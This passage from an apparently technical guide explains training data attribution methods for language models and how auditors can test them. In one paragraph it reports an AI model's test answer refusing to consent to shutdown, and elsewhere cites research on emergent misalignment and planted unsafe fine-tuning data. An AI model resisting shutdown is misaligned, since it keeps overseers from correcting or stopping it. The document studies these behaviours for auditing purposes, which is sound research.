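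Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. A training example's Shapley value is the average change in the result from adding it, taken over every possible order of adding the examples one at a time. If the one-parameter model starts at 0, the target 4 changes the result by 4 when it comes first, by 1.5 when it comes second, and by 1 when it comes last. Its Shapley value is the average, 2.17. Each target 1 gets −0.08, and the three values add up to the model's result of 2.

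This makes Shapley values attractive for dividing credit or payment, because nothing is left over and identical examples get equal shares. They answer the auditor's question less well, because removing the 4 lowers the result by 1, not by its Shapley value of 2.17. They also take a very large amount of computation, since 20 examples already have more than a million subsets. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, say that both Shapley values and leave-one-out retraining require a prohibitive amount of computation even for small models.

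### What the developer needs to keep

All of these methods need the training examples themselves. Beyond that, their requirements differ a great deal:

| Method | What it estimates | What the developer must have saved |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function with EK-FAC | The PBRF, a small adjustment to the finished model | The final model |
| TracIn | The total of an example's direct contributions | Several checkpoints and their learning rates |
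| SOURCE | The average effect of removal, including later training | A few checkpoints, the learning rates, and which data belonged to which stage |
| MAGIC | The effect of removal on one particular model | Everything needed to replay the run exactly: a starting checkpoint, data order, seeds and optimizer state |
| Datamodels and Shapley values | The result of training on other subsets | The training code and settings, to train many new models |
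| TRAK | Roughly what a datamodel estimates | One or more trained models |

A company that kept only its final model can still use EK-FAC or TRAK, but it can't recover the checkpoints that SOURCE needs. This is another reason to keep a few checkpoints from each stage of training.

### Turning a behaviour into a number

Each of these methods explains a number, so the auditor must choose a number to represent "recommends the flawed release". For the gradient-based methods, this number must change smoothly with the parameters. A yes-or-no check of whether the answer names the flawed version won't work for them, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the answer the same.

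The simplest measure of a behaviour is the log-probability of one answer to one prompt, which Grosse and colleagues used. The scores are easy to interpret because an influence of 1 means that adding a copy of the training passage would multiply the probability of the answer by about 2.7. The disadvantage is that every part of the answer affects the score. If the auditor uses a full reply, with an explanation and ten lines of code, most of the influence may come from pages from which the model learned to write Python.

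A contrast helps to remove this. The auditor can write two answers that differ only in the version number and use

f = log P(answer with the flawed release) − log P(answer with a safe release)

Comparing how training data affects two answers mostly cancels out the effect of data that makes both more likely. *Under the Influence* makes similar comparisons between paired sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself".

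One prompt may also be unrepresentative, so the auditor could average the contrast over a hundred ways of asking for code that fetches a web page. Averaging the hundred gradients gives the gradient of the average contrast, so this still requires only one search through the training data.

Some behaviours, such as flattery, have no fixed wording. For these, Kowal and colleagues use a direction in the model's activations, the numbers that a layer produces while it processes text. A direction is a fixed list of weights, v, chosen so that the weighted sum of the activations is high when the text shows the trait. Concept Influence uses that sum as f:

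f = v · (activations at one layer)

The rest of the influence formula stays the same. In one example, a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions answered a question about how to get revenge by recommending a weapon and mentioning identity checks and speech laws. The ordinary influence function linked the reply to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence linked it to data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

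The choice of f can change the answer considerably. On three of the four datasets that Kowal and colleagues tested, scores from the two methods correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45. Using a direction also requires assuming that it represents the behaviour. For the assistant, the contrast between two version numbers seems better because the auditor knows exactly which words matter.

### What Grosse and colleagues found in 2023

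Before 2023, researchers had applied influence functions only to models with up to about 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues studied four language models from Anthropic with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Searching the whole pretraining corpus would have taken too much computation. For most behaviours they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages, and for some they used keyword matching to choose 10,000 candidates. They compressed the gradients for many test answers so that they could compare each training passage with all of them at once, rather than repeat the search for each answer.

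In one test answer, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training passages shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but were about unrelated subjects like church history. For the largest model, the top passage was from a science fiction novel in which a crew prepares to leave behind a computer called Hal. Another influential passage described a man struggling to survive in a desert. The larger models also showed this kind of thematic link in programming and mathematics, and across languages.

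Influence was concentrated, but not in just a few passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the answer. But single scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight plotted answers had a passage scoring above 1. The models had apparently learned these answers from many passages together, which is another reason to examine pages in groups.

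A passage had a strong influence only if the words related to the prompt came before the words related to the answer. For example, a page containing "install requests 2.31.0" might lead the model to complete "requests" with that version, while a page that gives the number before the package name might have little effect.

Grosse and colleagues left the parameters of the attention layers, which move information between tokens, out of their analysis and studied only pretrained models. The shutdown answer came from a fine-tuned assistant, so the scores help explain why the pretrained model could produce such an answer, but not why the assistant gave it. They also did not retrain the model without the influential passages.

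### What studies from 2025 and 2026 added

More recently, researchers have often changed the training data and retrained the model. *Under the Influence* did this with small models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. After retraining confirmed which sentences taught a grammatical pattern or fact, the researchers checked whether attribution identified those sentences. On average, the top-scoring examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact.

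Studies of factual knowledge found something similar. *Under the Influence* cites 2025 work by Chang and colleagues in which an influence method was worse than keyword search at finding text that states a fact. Ruis and colleagues studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. The scores weren't necessarily wrong. Matlin and colleagues note that influential examples can support an answer without stating it, for instance by making a certain kind of answer more likely. An auditor should use a search engine to find pages that mention the flawed release, and attribution to look for causes that don't mention it.

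Coalson and colleagues (2025), whose work Matlin and colleagues summarise, tried to reduce toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters by ranking its training documents with EK-FAC and removing the highest-ranked ones. Removing the top 10% reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores reflected common function words and odd tokens in harmless text as well as toxic passages.

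They then scored individual tokens, subtracted the influence on non-toxic text, and looked for clusters of high-scoring tokens. These clusters made up about 2% of all tokens. Penalising them during training reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to 1 billion parameters, with little loss of fluency. Whole documents had been too large a unit to isolate the cause. The same might be true of the unsafe recommendation, if it comes from single lines in long and otherwise useful files.

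Kowal and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Half of the examples in each of their datasets were bad. They ranked the examples, removed some, fine-tuned again, and had another language model rate how "evil" the answers were. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the ratings. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make the model behave worse than training on everything. With insecure code, the full dataset produced an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and the top-ranked examples alone produced a score about ten times higher.

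Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions in these tests and took almost the same time (1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161). A simpler method, which only measures how strongly each training example activates the direction v, took 57 seconds. It worked well when the bad data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely when the bad data was incorrect mathematics, perhaps because mathematical errors contain nothing recognisably evil.

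The filter did best, however, on a real dataset of conversations with an assistant. Fine-tuning on the 5% of examples it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score as fine-tuning on all of them, and lowered the evil score from about 2.3 to 0.8. A filter that takes little compute may therefore be a sensible first pass, as long as the auditor doesn't treat a low score as proof that an example is harmless.

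Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, train on the model's output and measure the effect on the training examples, rather than the reverse. They train one copy of the model to make a text it wrote more likely and another to make it less likely, then compare the two copies' losses on each training example. Reversing the direction makes sense because the influence formula is symmetric when f is the loss on the output, so swapping the output and the training example leaves the score unchanged. The method needs only the training examples' losses, not their gradients.

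Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on small models trained on Wikipedia abstracts or on old books. For four passages in the style of the books, they removed the 20 to 100 highest-scoring examples and retrained. The loss on the passages rose more than when they removed examples chosen by keyword search or two other methods. This test was small, though. The method also ranks examples by the size of the change and ignores its direction, so it could put the tutorial near the top of the list without showing whether the tutorial had encouraged or discouraged the unsafe recommendation.

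## Checking whether attribution scores are right

An attribution method always gives a training document a score, even when the score is wrong. Retraining the full model to check the score would usually cost too much, so researchers test attribution methods on small models they can retrain many times, or on training data set up so that they already know which documents matter. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another, so an auditor needs to know which test a reported accuracy comes from.

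### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well a method predicts the results of training on different parts of the data. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) sets out the calculation:

1. Choose one model output and score every training example for it.
2. Draw random subsets of the training data. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the scores of its examples.
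3. Train a model on each subset and measure the real output.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted output and again by measured output, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if they match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
5. Repeat this for other outputs and take the average.

Suppose four websites in the corpus discuss the package. Site A hosts the tutorial, site B republishes it, site C is a forum that mentions the flawed release, and site D recommends a safe one. The output is the contrast between the flawed and the safe release from the previous section. An attribution method gives A a score of 3, B 2, C 1 and D −1. The auditor then trains four small models on two sites each:

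| Sites used | Predicted output | Measured output | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 4 | 1.9 | 2 | 1 |
| B and D | 1 | 0.4 | 3 | 3 |
| C and D | 0 | −0.6 | 4 | 4 |

For n subsets without ties, where d is the difference between a subset's two ranks:

LDS = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2 ÷ 60 = 0.8

The method overestimated the combined effect of A and B because they contain the same text, so the second copy adds little. Adding up individual scores can't account for this overlap. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that two sets of data can have identical individual scores and still behave differently in combination.

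A score of 0.8 from four subsets is weak evidence, since a random ranking would do at least as well one time in six. Real tests need far more subsets, and *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of retraining runs in the hundreds. At $2.75 million for a full Olmo 3 run, training on 200 random halves of the data would cost about $275 million. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) notes that such tests are too expensive even for choosing a method's settings.

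LDS also doesn't measure the size of effects. Multiplying every score by ten would leave LDS unchanged, so even with a perfect LDS, the auditor wouldn't know whether the tutorial made the unsafe recommendation slightly more likely or ten times more likely. A method that ranks random halves of the corpus well may also be poor at predicting the effect of removing one page.

### Removing data and retraining

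Deng and colleagues removed a single example from one training step, ran the remaining steps with the same data in the same order, and compared the measured change with the estimate. They traced the errors to formulas that don't match how the developer trained the model, approximations within the formulas, and small differences in hardware arithmetic.

The main error of the first kind came from assuming plain gradient descent, and their AdamW version corrects it. With that correction, the rank correlation reached 0.84 for GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate tested, but only 0.09 for a small image classifier at a high one. Most of the remaining error came from treating the effects of a removal as proportional to its size. This error builds up with every later training step, so the estimates were best for examples used near the end.

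Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts which examples have the largest attribution errors, without retraining. Its ranking correlated at 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors, though only on small models that recognise handwritten digits. If the formula works on language models, auditors could use it to mark the least reliable scores in an attribution report.

A more common test is to remove the highest-ranked documents together, retrain, and measure how much the behaviour weakens. The result is close to what an auditor wants to know, but it needs two comparisons. Retraining without the same number of randomly chosen documents shows how much of the change comes from having less data, and testing on ordinary text shows whether removing the highest-ranked documents has damaged the model in general.

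This test gives little evidence about the documents that stay in. If removing 100 pages halves the rate of unsafe recommendations, removing a different 100 might have done the same. If the removal changes nothing, the scores may be wrong, or thousands of similar pages still in the data may be enough to sustain the behaviour.

### Invented facts and planted examples

Researchers can avoid most of the retraining by teaching a model something it could have learned from only a few documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts. Some were about made-up functions that each always return the same made-up value. Others were rules for sending objects to one of two queues, such as a rule that depends on whether a vehicle has stalled. The researchers then asked the model about each fact in a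 new wording and checked whether attribution ranked the documents that taught that fact above all others.

*Bergson* (2026), an open-source attribution library, includes a similar set of synthetic facts for models that are too large to retrain many times. These tests work well for facts but are less informative about habits, such as a general tendency to recommend older software. Nobody can list the correct documents for such a tendency, because no single document has to state it.

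Jiao and colleagues planted fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and fine-tuned models on the mixture. They measured how well each attribution method ranked the unsafe examples, on a scale where 1 means all of them came first. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, a gradient method called LESS scored 0.70 and EK-FAC scored 0.61. When the harmless data also included safe replies to unsafe requests, the scores fell to 0.48 and 0.33, because the methods ranked refusals highly along with the harmful answers they resembled.

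WildGuard, a classifier that uses only the text and doesn't estimate influence, scored 0.83 without the refusals and 0.82 with them. A high score on this test therefore doesn't prove that a method can measure influence, so Jiao and colleagues also removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retrained the model, which made it safer.

### Repetition and look-alikes

Yu and colleagues could change one property of their data at a time. When one document taught each made-up function, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per function, fewer than 10% of its 50 highest-ranked documents were correct. The same change lowered EK-FAC's accuracy from 70% to 45%. They then added distractors, which were lines in exactly the same format as the test question but about other functions. TRAK's accuracy dropped to almost zero, however many documents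 taught each function.

Part of the cause is the loss. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, then

gradient of the ordinary loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss

where the log-odds loss is −log(p ÷ (1 − p)). Once the model predicts a token with 99% confidence, the first factor shrinks its gradient to a hundredth. Repetition probably makes this worse, because a model that has seen a fact 50 times is confident about exactly the tokens that state it. The document's score then comes mostly from its other words.

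Yu and colleagues tried two remedies, using the log-odds loss and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. On data with 50 documents per function and distractors, the share of correct documents from a plain comparison of gradients was 1% with neither remedy, 35% with the log-odds loss alone, 30% with the ten-token limit alone, and 100% with both.

The new loss also helped in a test on a separate set of real facts, which involved removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining the model. When the most documents were removed, the new loss increased the drop in the model's accuracy on those facts from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both remedies together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. All these tests used fine-tuned models and one-token answers, whereas a version number such as 2.31.0 usually takes several tokens.

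Low scores for repeated documents aren't always mistakes, however, since removing one of many similar pages changes very little. A test that counts how many of the 50 pages a method finds measures how well it identifies the group, not whether it scores each page's individual effect correctly. So an auditor who wants a score for a group of pages should ask for evidence that the method works at that level of repetition.

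Formatting can also distort attribution scores. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice, and JSON (a structured data format). Gradients from different benchmarks had a similarity of about 0.4 when the answers had the same type of format, while gradients from the same benchmark had a similarity near zero when the types differed. For the coding assistant, a simple comparison of gradients could therefore give high scores to any training answer that is a short code block, whatever package it installs. Some of that influence may be real, since such examples teach the model how to lay out an answer, but that influence doesn't explain the version number.

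### Stating a fact and changing an answer

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared a gradient method called TrackStar with BM25, a standard text search formula that favours documents containing a query's rarer words. They used a model with 8 billion parameters and searched all 365 million passages of its training data. For 84.5% of facts, BM25's first ten results included a passage that stated the fact, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar.

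They then trained the finished model for one extra step on each retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Passages from TrackStar raised this probability by 2.11% on average, and passages from BM25 raised it by 0.83%. In a smaller search limited to Wikipedia sentences, those retrieved by TrackStar raised it by 0.90%, while those already labelled as stating the fact raised it by only 0.52%.

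These results are possible because a model can learn an answer from text that never states it. A passage saying that someone was born in Amsterdam makes "Dutch" a better guess for their native language, and many pages that mention English make "English" a more likely answer to any question about languages. But a page that states a well-known fact may have little effect on a model that has already learned it. Text search is good at finding statements of a fact, but it can't show what the model had already learned.

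The extra-step test also has a weakness, because it measures the effect of seeing a passage once more at the end of training rather than the effect of never having seen it. As with TracIn, the effect of one small step can be estimated by comparing gradients. TrackStar calculates something similar, so the test probably favours gradient methods.

*Under the Influence* provides stronger evidence because it retrained models without the relevant text. For each fact in one experiment, the researchers removed every Wikipedia sentence they could find that named both the subject and the answer, such as France and Paris. They also removed sentences that named only one of the two if that name was fairly rare. The original model correctly answered about 660 of the 3,221 questions tested, one for each fact. The retrained model got 261 of these wrong but still answered around 400 correctly, so much of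 the text that seemed to teach a fact wasn't necessary.

The researchers examined the ten sentences that K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, ranked highest for each fact that did disappear. Only 19% of these sentences named both the subject and the answer, while 66% named just one of them. Some of these may have shaped the model's guesses, but others look like errors. About 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame these fragments on a step that rescales every gradient to the same length, which exaggerates single words in very short texts.

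Grammar gave clearer results. Removing sentences that use words like "anymore" after a negative from the training data lowered a model's accuracy on that pattern from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Up to half of the sentences that the attribution methods ranked highest contained the pattern. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the highest-ranked sentences contained the relevant pattern. K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and comparing gradients without correcting for curvature was the weakest method throughout. The study trained each model only once and scored samples of about 5 million sentences, so small differences between methods may not mean much.

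### Does text search do better?

The published answers conflict, mainly because the tests differ:

| Study | What the method had to find | BM25 | Best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | A passage that states the fact, in the first ten results | 84.5% of facts | 51.5% of facts |
| Jiao and colleagues | Supporting documents after changes to names, in the first 50 results | 31% of documents | 63% of documents |
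| *Under the Influence* | Sentences with words like "himself", in the first ten results | 100% of results | 30% of results |

BM25 does well when the right documents share rare words with the query. Jiao and colleagues removed this advantage by replacing names in the supporting documents, for instance "Microsoft" with "Google". BM25 remained strong in Yu and colleagues' tests because each made-up function had a unique name. In *Under the Influence*, the pairs of sentences differed only in a word such as "himself" or "herself", a difference that a word search can find.

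In *Under the Influence*, BM25 did worse than the gradient methods on facts, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. The paper ranked sentences by the difference between their scores for a right and a wrong answer. For BM25, this cancels everything except the answer, so if the answer is France, a sentence that mentions only France scores about as well as one that mentions both Paris and France. BM25's results improved substantially when the ranking used only the right answer.

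Any attribution report should include a text search for comparison. If attribution finds nothing that the search missed, it has added little.

### When methods disagree

*Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro et al., 2026) ranked 100,000 documents for each of 100 prompts, once with BM25 and once with EK-FAC. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the two top-100 lists shared only 11 documents on average, though chance alone would give 0.1. The overlap ranged from almost complete for some prompts to none for others.

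Anders and colleagues suggest using text search to make a shortlist and attribution to refine it. This saves a lot of computation, but it can discard the evidence an auditor is looking for. A shortlist of BM25's top 1,000 documents would have missed 72% of EK-FAC's top 100.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods of four kinds, based on gradients, the model's internal activations, separate models that compare meaning, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models on five datasets each, which gave 35 models, and had every method score 1,000 documents per model. The rankings from gradient methods had almost no correlation with those from the models that compare meaning. Even among gradient methods, those with and without a curvature correction produced nearly unrelated rankings.

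The study also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. This measure can overstate agreement, because the prediction can succeed even when one method's order is the reverse of the other's. The study didn't establish which methods were right, but they can't all be estimating the same effect accurately.

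Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. Suppose the company blames the unsafe recommendation on the supplier of its 50,000 coding answers, and those answers really were responsible. If each method had a 10% chance of wrongly clearing the supplier, and the methods' errors were independent, a supplier who tried four methods would have a 34% chance of finding at least one that cleared it. With twelve methods, the chance would be 72%. The company could also search for a method that blames the supplier. Both sides could also try different settings within a method, such as the loss in TRAK, since these can change the result.

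The parties should agree on the method, its settings, the prompts and the test before anyone calculates a score. They can publish a hash of the plan in advance, as a developer would for a corpus. If someone later has a good reason to try another method, the report should include the results of both methods.

### Judging an attribution report

An auditor who receives a finished report could work through it as follows:

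1. **Find the exact question.** The report should name the output it measured, the prompts, the documents or sources it considered removing, and the stage of training. A score for one document doesn't answer a question about a supplier.
2. **Compare the report with the plan.** Ask for every method and setting that anyone tried, including those that gave unwelcome results.
3. **Check which documents received scores.** If the company scored only a sample or a shortlist from a text search, the report can't clear the rest of the corpus.
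4. **Look for a test on a similar case.** It should use the same model or a close relative, the same stage of training and a similar amount of repetition. It should also include harmless documents in the same format as the suspect ones.
5. **Compare the results with simpler methods.** A text search and a random selection of documents are the minimum.
6. **Ask for a removal test.** If the suspect data came from fine-tuning, the company can often repeat that stage without it, using several random seeds, and also without a random group of the same size. For pretraining data, a smaller model may have to do, which makes the evidence weaker.
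7. **Match the conclusion to the evidence.** A high score by itself is a reason to investigate a source. A successful removal test supports the claim that the source contributed to the behaviour. A low score helps to clear a source only if the method found comparable documents when the answer was known.

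## Running attribution on a pretraining corpus

Most of the tests described so far used small models or fine-tuning datasets. If the unsafe recommendation came from pretraining, the auditor has far more text to search. Suppose the coding assistant has 8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on ten trillion tokens in ten billion documents. Scoring every document is possible but takes about as much computation as training the model, and most ways to reduce that computation lose some accuracy.

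### The cost of scoring everything

Gradient-based methods need a gradient for each document. A model performs about two operations per parameter to process a token, and about four more to work backwards from the loss to the gradient. For the whole corpus, this comes to

6 × (8 × 10⁹ parameters) × (10¹³ tokens) = 4.8 × 10²³ operations

Training on every token once takes the same number of operations, since training consists mostly of calculating gradients. At 400 trillion operations per second, one processor would need about 330,000 hours, and 1,024 processors would need two weeks. The published figures for Olmo 3 imply a price of about $2 per processor-hour, which would make the total about $670,000.

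As with the 7-billion-parameter model considered earlier, the full gradients would be far too large to store, at about 160 exabytes. Some tests in *Traceprop* used gradient sketches of 2 kilobytes per example. At that size, sketches for the whole corpus would fill 20 terabytes, less than the text itself. To answer a new question, the developer would calculate one new gradient and compare its sketch with the stored ones.

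The developer could also avoid storing gradients. *Bergson* offers a streaming mode that compares each training gradient with questions chosen in advance, saves the scores and discards the gradient. Streaming doesn't require compression, so it avoids compression error, but any question the auditor thinks of later requires another full pass. It suits a single investigation with fixed prompts, while a developer who expects many investigations would do better to keep sketches.

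### Random projection and its error

The usual way to make a sketch is random projection. In its simplest form, this method computes each number in the sketch by flipping the signs of randomly chosen gradient entries and then summing all the entries. The same flips apply to every document.

The gradients (2, 1) and (1, 3) have a dot product of 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. With no sign flips, their entries sum to 3 and 4, and the product of the sums is 12. Flipping the sign of the second entry in each gradient gives sums of 1 and −2, with a product of −2. The other two combinations of flips give −2 and 12, so the average over all four is 5, the same as the dot product. A real sketch uses many random patterns of flips and averages the products.

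If every gradient has length 1, dot products lie between −1 and 1, and the typical error with k numbers per sketch is about 1 ÷ √k. The appendix to *Traceprop* also quotes a worst-case bound. With high probability, no pair among n documents has an error larger than ε if

(ε² − ε³) × k ≥ 12 × ln n

For ten billion documents, the right-hand side is 276. With 4,096 numbers per document, the error is at most about 0.31. With 512 numbers, the left-hand side is at most 76 for any ε, so the bound gives no guarantee.

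This worst case covers all 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs of documents at once. An auditor compares one question with ten billion documents, so the number of false matches is more informative. The table's last column estimates how many unrelated documents would reach a similarity of 0.1 by chance, assuming their true similarity is 0 and the errors are normally distributed. The storage figures assume four bytes per number.

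| Numbers per document | Storage | Typical error | Worst-case bound | Unrelated documents reaching 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 20 terabytes | 0.044 | None | About 120 million |
| 4,096 | 164 terabytes | 0.016 | 0.31 | About 1 |
| 65,536 | 2.6 petabytes | 0.004 | 0.07 | None |

If the tutorial's true similarity to the unsafe answer is 0.1, an auditor using the smallest sketch could not distinguish it from 120 million false matches. The errors partly cancel when the auditor adds up scores for many different documents, so small sketches are more useful for questions about a whole website than about one page.

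### Compressing gradients layer by layer

Projection itself can take a lot of memory. For a model with 8 billion parameters and sketches of about 4,000 numbers, the table of random values would take up 128 terabytes, according to *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024). The paper's method, LoGra, reduces this to about 1 gigabyte.

For each token, training multiplies every value entering a layer by every gradient at the layer's outputs, then adds the results over all tokens to get the layer's gradient. LoGra shortens the list of input values and the list of output gradients before multiplying them, so the software never has to build the full gradient. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, shortening each list to 64 numbers gives a sketch of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. The two projection tables together have about 520,000 entries, compared with 69 billion for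 ordinary projection. The worst-case bound above doesn't cover sketches made this way.

Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a billion tokens of web text. EK-FAC would have needed 11,300 hours on an A100 processor to handle 256 questions, because it has to recalculate the training gradients for each batch of questions. At LoGra's measured speeds, one A100 could make all the sketches in about 59 hours and compare them with the 256 questions in under two hours. On models small enough to retrain, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and more accurate than the other methods tested.

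The sketches for that billion tokens filled 3.5 terabytes. At the same rate, ten trillion tokens would take 590,000 A100-hours and 35 petabytes. Choe and colleagues give approximate cloud prices of $4 an hour for an A100 and $0.03 an hour for a terabyte of storage. At those prices, making the sketches would cost $2.4 million and storing them about $9 million a year, so a developer should decide in advance how long it needs them.

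### A complete search in 2024

In 2024, Chang and colleagues used TrackStar, the method they compared with text search, to score a whole pretraining corpus without first making a shortlist. The corpus had 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. They used a two-sided projection like LoGra's to make a sketch of 65,536 numbers for each passage, and the full set took up 87 terabytes. Larger sketches were still improving the results for the 8-billion-parameter model when the researchers reached their memory limit.

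TrackStar also makes three corrections to the gradients. It divides each entry by its usual size, which the optimizer already estimated during training. It reduces the weight of directions that all the test questions share, such as those related to their common wording. Finally, it scales every sketch to the same length, which made the largest difference. Without the last two corrections, long, irrelevant passages dominated the results, and the top ten included a passage stating the fact for only 1.5% of facts. Scaling alone raised this to 39%, and adding the correction for shared directions raised it to 51.5%.

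Chang and colleagues also found that a method that works on a small collection may not work on a large one. They measured how highly TRAK ranked sentences that stated a fact, on a scale where 1 means that such a sentence always came first. TRAK scored 0.401 with about 300 other candidates per fact, but 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences in the collection. An auditor should therefore ask how many documents a method had to search in its tests.

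### Scoring a shortlist

The simplest way to save computation is to find promising documents with a text search and calculate gradients only for those. A shortlist of a million documents has about a billion tokens, one ten-thousandth of the corpus. Scoring it would take about 33 processor-hours and cost around $70.

Shortlisting documents with a word search only helps if the search finds the influential documents. Choe and colleagues warn that it can miss influential text that is related in meaning to the answer but shares few words with it. Anders and colleagues found that BM25 shortlists missed most of the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest.

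As a partial check on the shortlist, the auditor can also score a million documents chosen at random from the rest of the corpus. If none scores high, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 30,000 high-scoring documents remain outside the shortlist. That would rule out a widespread cause but not a small set of planted pages.

### Smaller models as stand-ins

The compute needed for a gradient pass is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so using a smaller proxy model can reduce the compute needed for attribution. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used TRAK to predict how GPT-2 would behave after training on different subsets of a dataset. Attribution scores calculated from GPT-2 itself had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.169. A proxy two thirds as large achieved 0.165, and one with only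 3% as many parameters achieved 0.104.

A proxy with 3% of the assistant's parameters would cut the gradient pass to about 1.4 × 10²² operations. Training the proxy on the full corpus would require about the same number again, although developers often train small models anyway, as the Olmo 3 team did when choosing its data mix.

In the same study, scores from a GPT-2 model that had not yet trained on the dataset had an LDS of 0.182, slightly better than the 0.161 from the fine-tuned model. So the scores may partly reflect general relationships between texts rather than what a particular model learned from them. LDS also averages over training runs, as Zhang and colleagues note, so a good LDS doesn't show that a proxy can explain one deployed assistant.

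Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, replace the gradient calculation with a much smaller text encoder, a model that turns each document into a short list of numbers. They first use a target model with 4 billion parameters to calculate gradient similarities for a sample of documents and questions. They then train an encoder with 68 million parameters so that the similarities between its lists rank the pairs in the same order. The encoder can then score new documents without calculating gradients.

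The encoder was 35 times faster than running LoGra on the target model and 18 times faster than running it on a proxy with 1.7 billion parameters. Including setup, the encoder took less total time than LoGra on that proxy after about 25,000 documents. In a test with a different target model, the encoder did almost as well as LESS at finding 66 toxic examples among 10,000 conversations, scoring 0.646 against 0.659. It took about six minutes including setup, while LESS took 80.

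These tests used small collections of similar material. Kachler and colleagues report that accuracy drops significantly on types of data the encoder didn't see in training, which is a serious problem for a web corpus. The encoder also reproduces the errors of the gradient method used to train it, including its lack of a curvature correction. It would make sense to build a shortlist with the encoder and then check it with real gradients.

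### Working out scores from groups

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) measures the effects of overlapping groups of documents and uses the overlaps to work out a score for each document. For example, if only one of seven documents affects an answer, three measurements are enough to find it. Suppose group A contains documents 1, 2, 3 and 4, group B contains 1, 2, 5 and 6, and group C contains 1, 3, 5 and 7. If groups A and C affect the answer but B doesn't, the cause must be document 3.

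STRIDE applies this idea in four steps:

1. Assign each training document at random to several groups.
2. For each group, fit a small add-on to the finished model that makes it better at predicting the group's text while leaving its other predictions roughly unchanged. This imitates extra training on the group.
3. Apply one add-on at a time and measure how much the loss on the answer changes.
4. Look for document scores that explain all the changes, with as many scores as possible equal to zero.

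If m out of n documents are influential, the number of groups needed is roughly proportional to m × ln(n ÷ m). For 50 influential documents among 11.4 million, the size of the paper's largest collection, the formula gives 617, and the researchers used 1,000 groups. For 50 among ten billion, it gives only 956.

The problem is the assumption that so few documents matter. Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1% of passages accounted for at most about half of the positive influence, and 1% of this corpus would be 100 million documents. If 10,000 pages taught the assistant to recommend the flawed release, STRIDE would need about 138,000 groups, according to the formula. With too few groups, it might identify a few dozen of those pages and score the rest zero.

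Dagli and colleagues tested STRIDE on four models, which they trained on 2.7 to 18.2 billion tokens. The table gives the LDS for each model and the time needed to answer 500 questions about the largest one on one H100 processor. TF-IDF is a word search similar to BM25, GTE compares texts by meaning, and AirRep is an encoder trained on the results of many small training runs.

| Method | 286 million parameters | 537 million | 897 million | 1.38 billion | Hours for the largest model |
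|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 | 8.3 |
| GTE | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 | 3.0 |
| LoGra | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 52 (extrapolated) |
| AirRep | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | Not run | 116 (extrapolated) |
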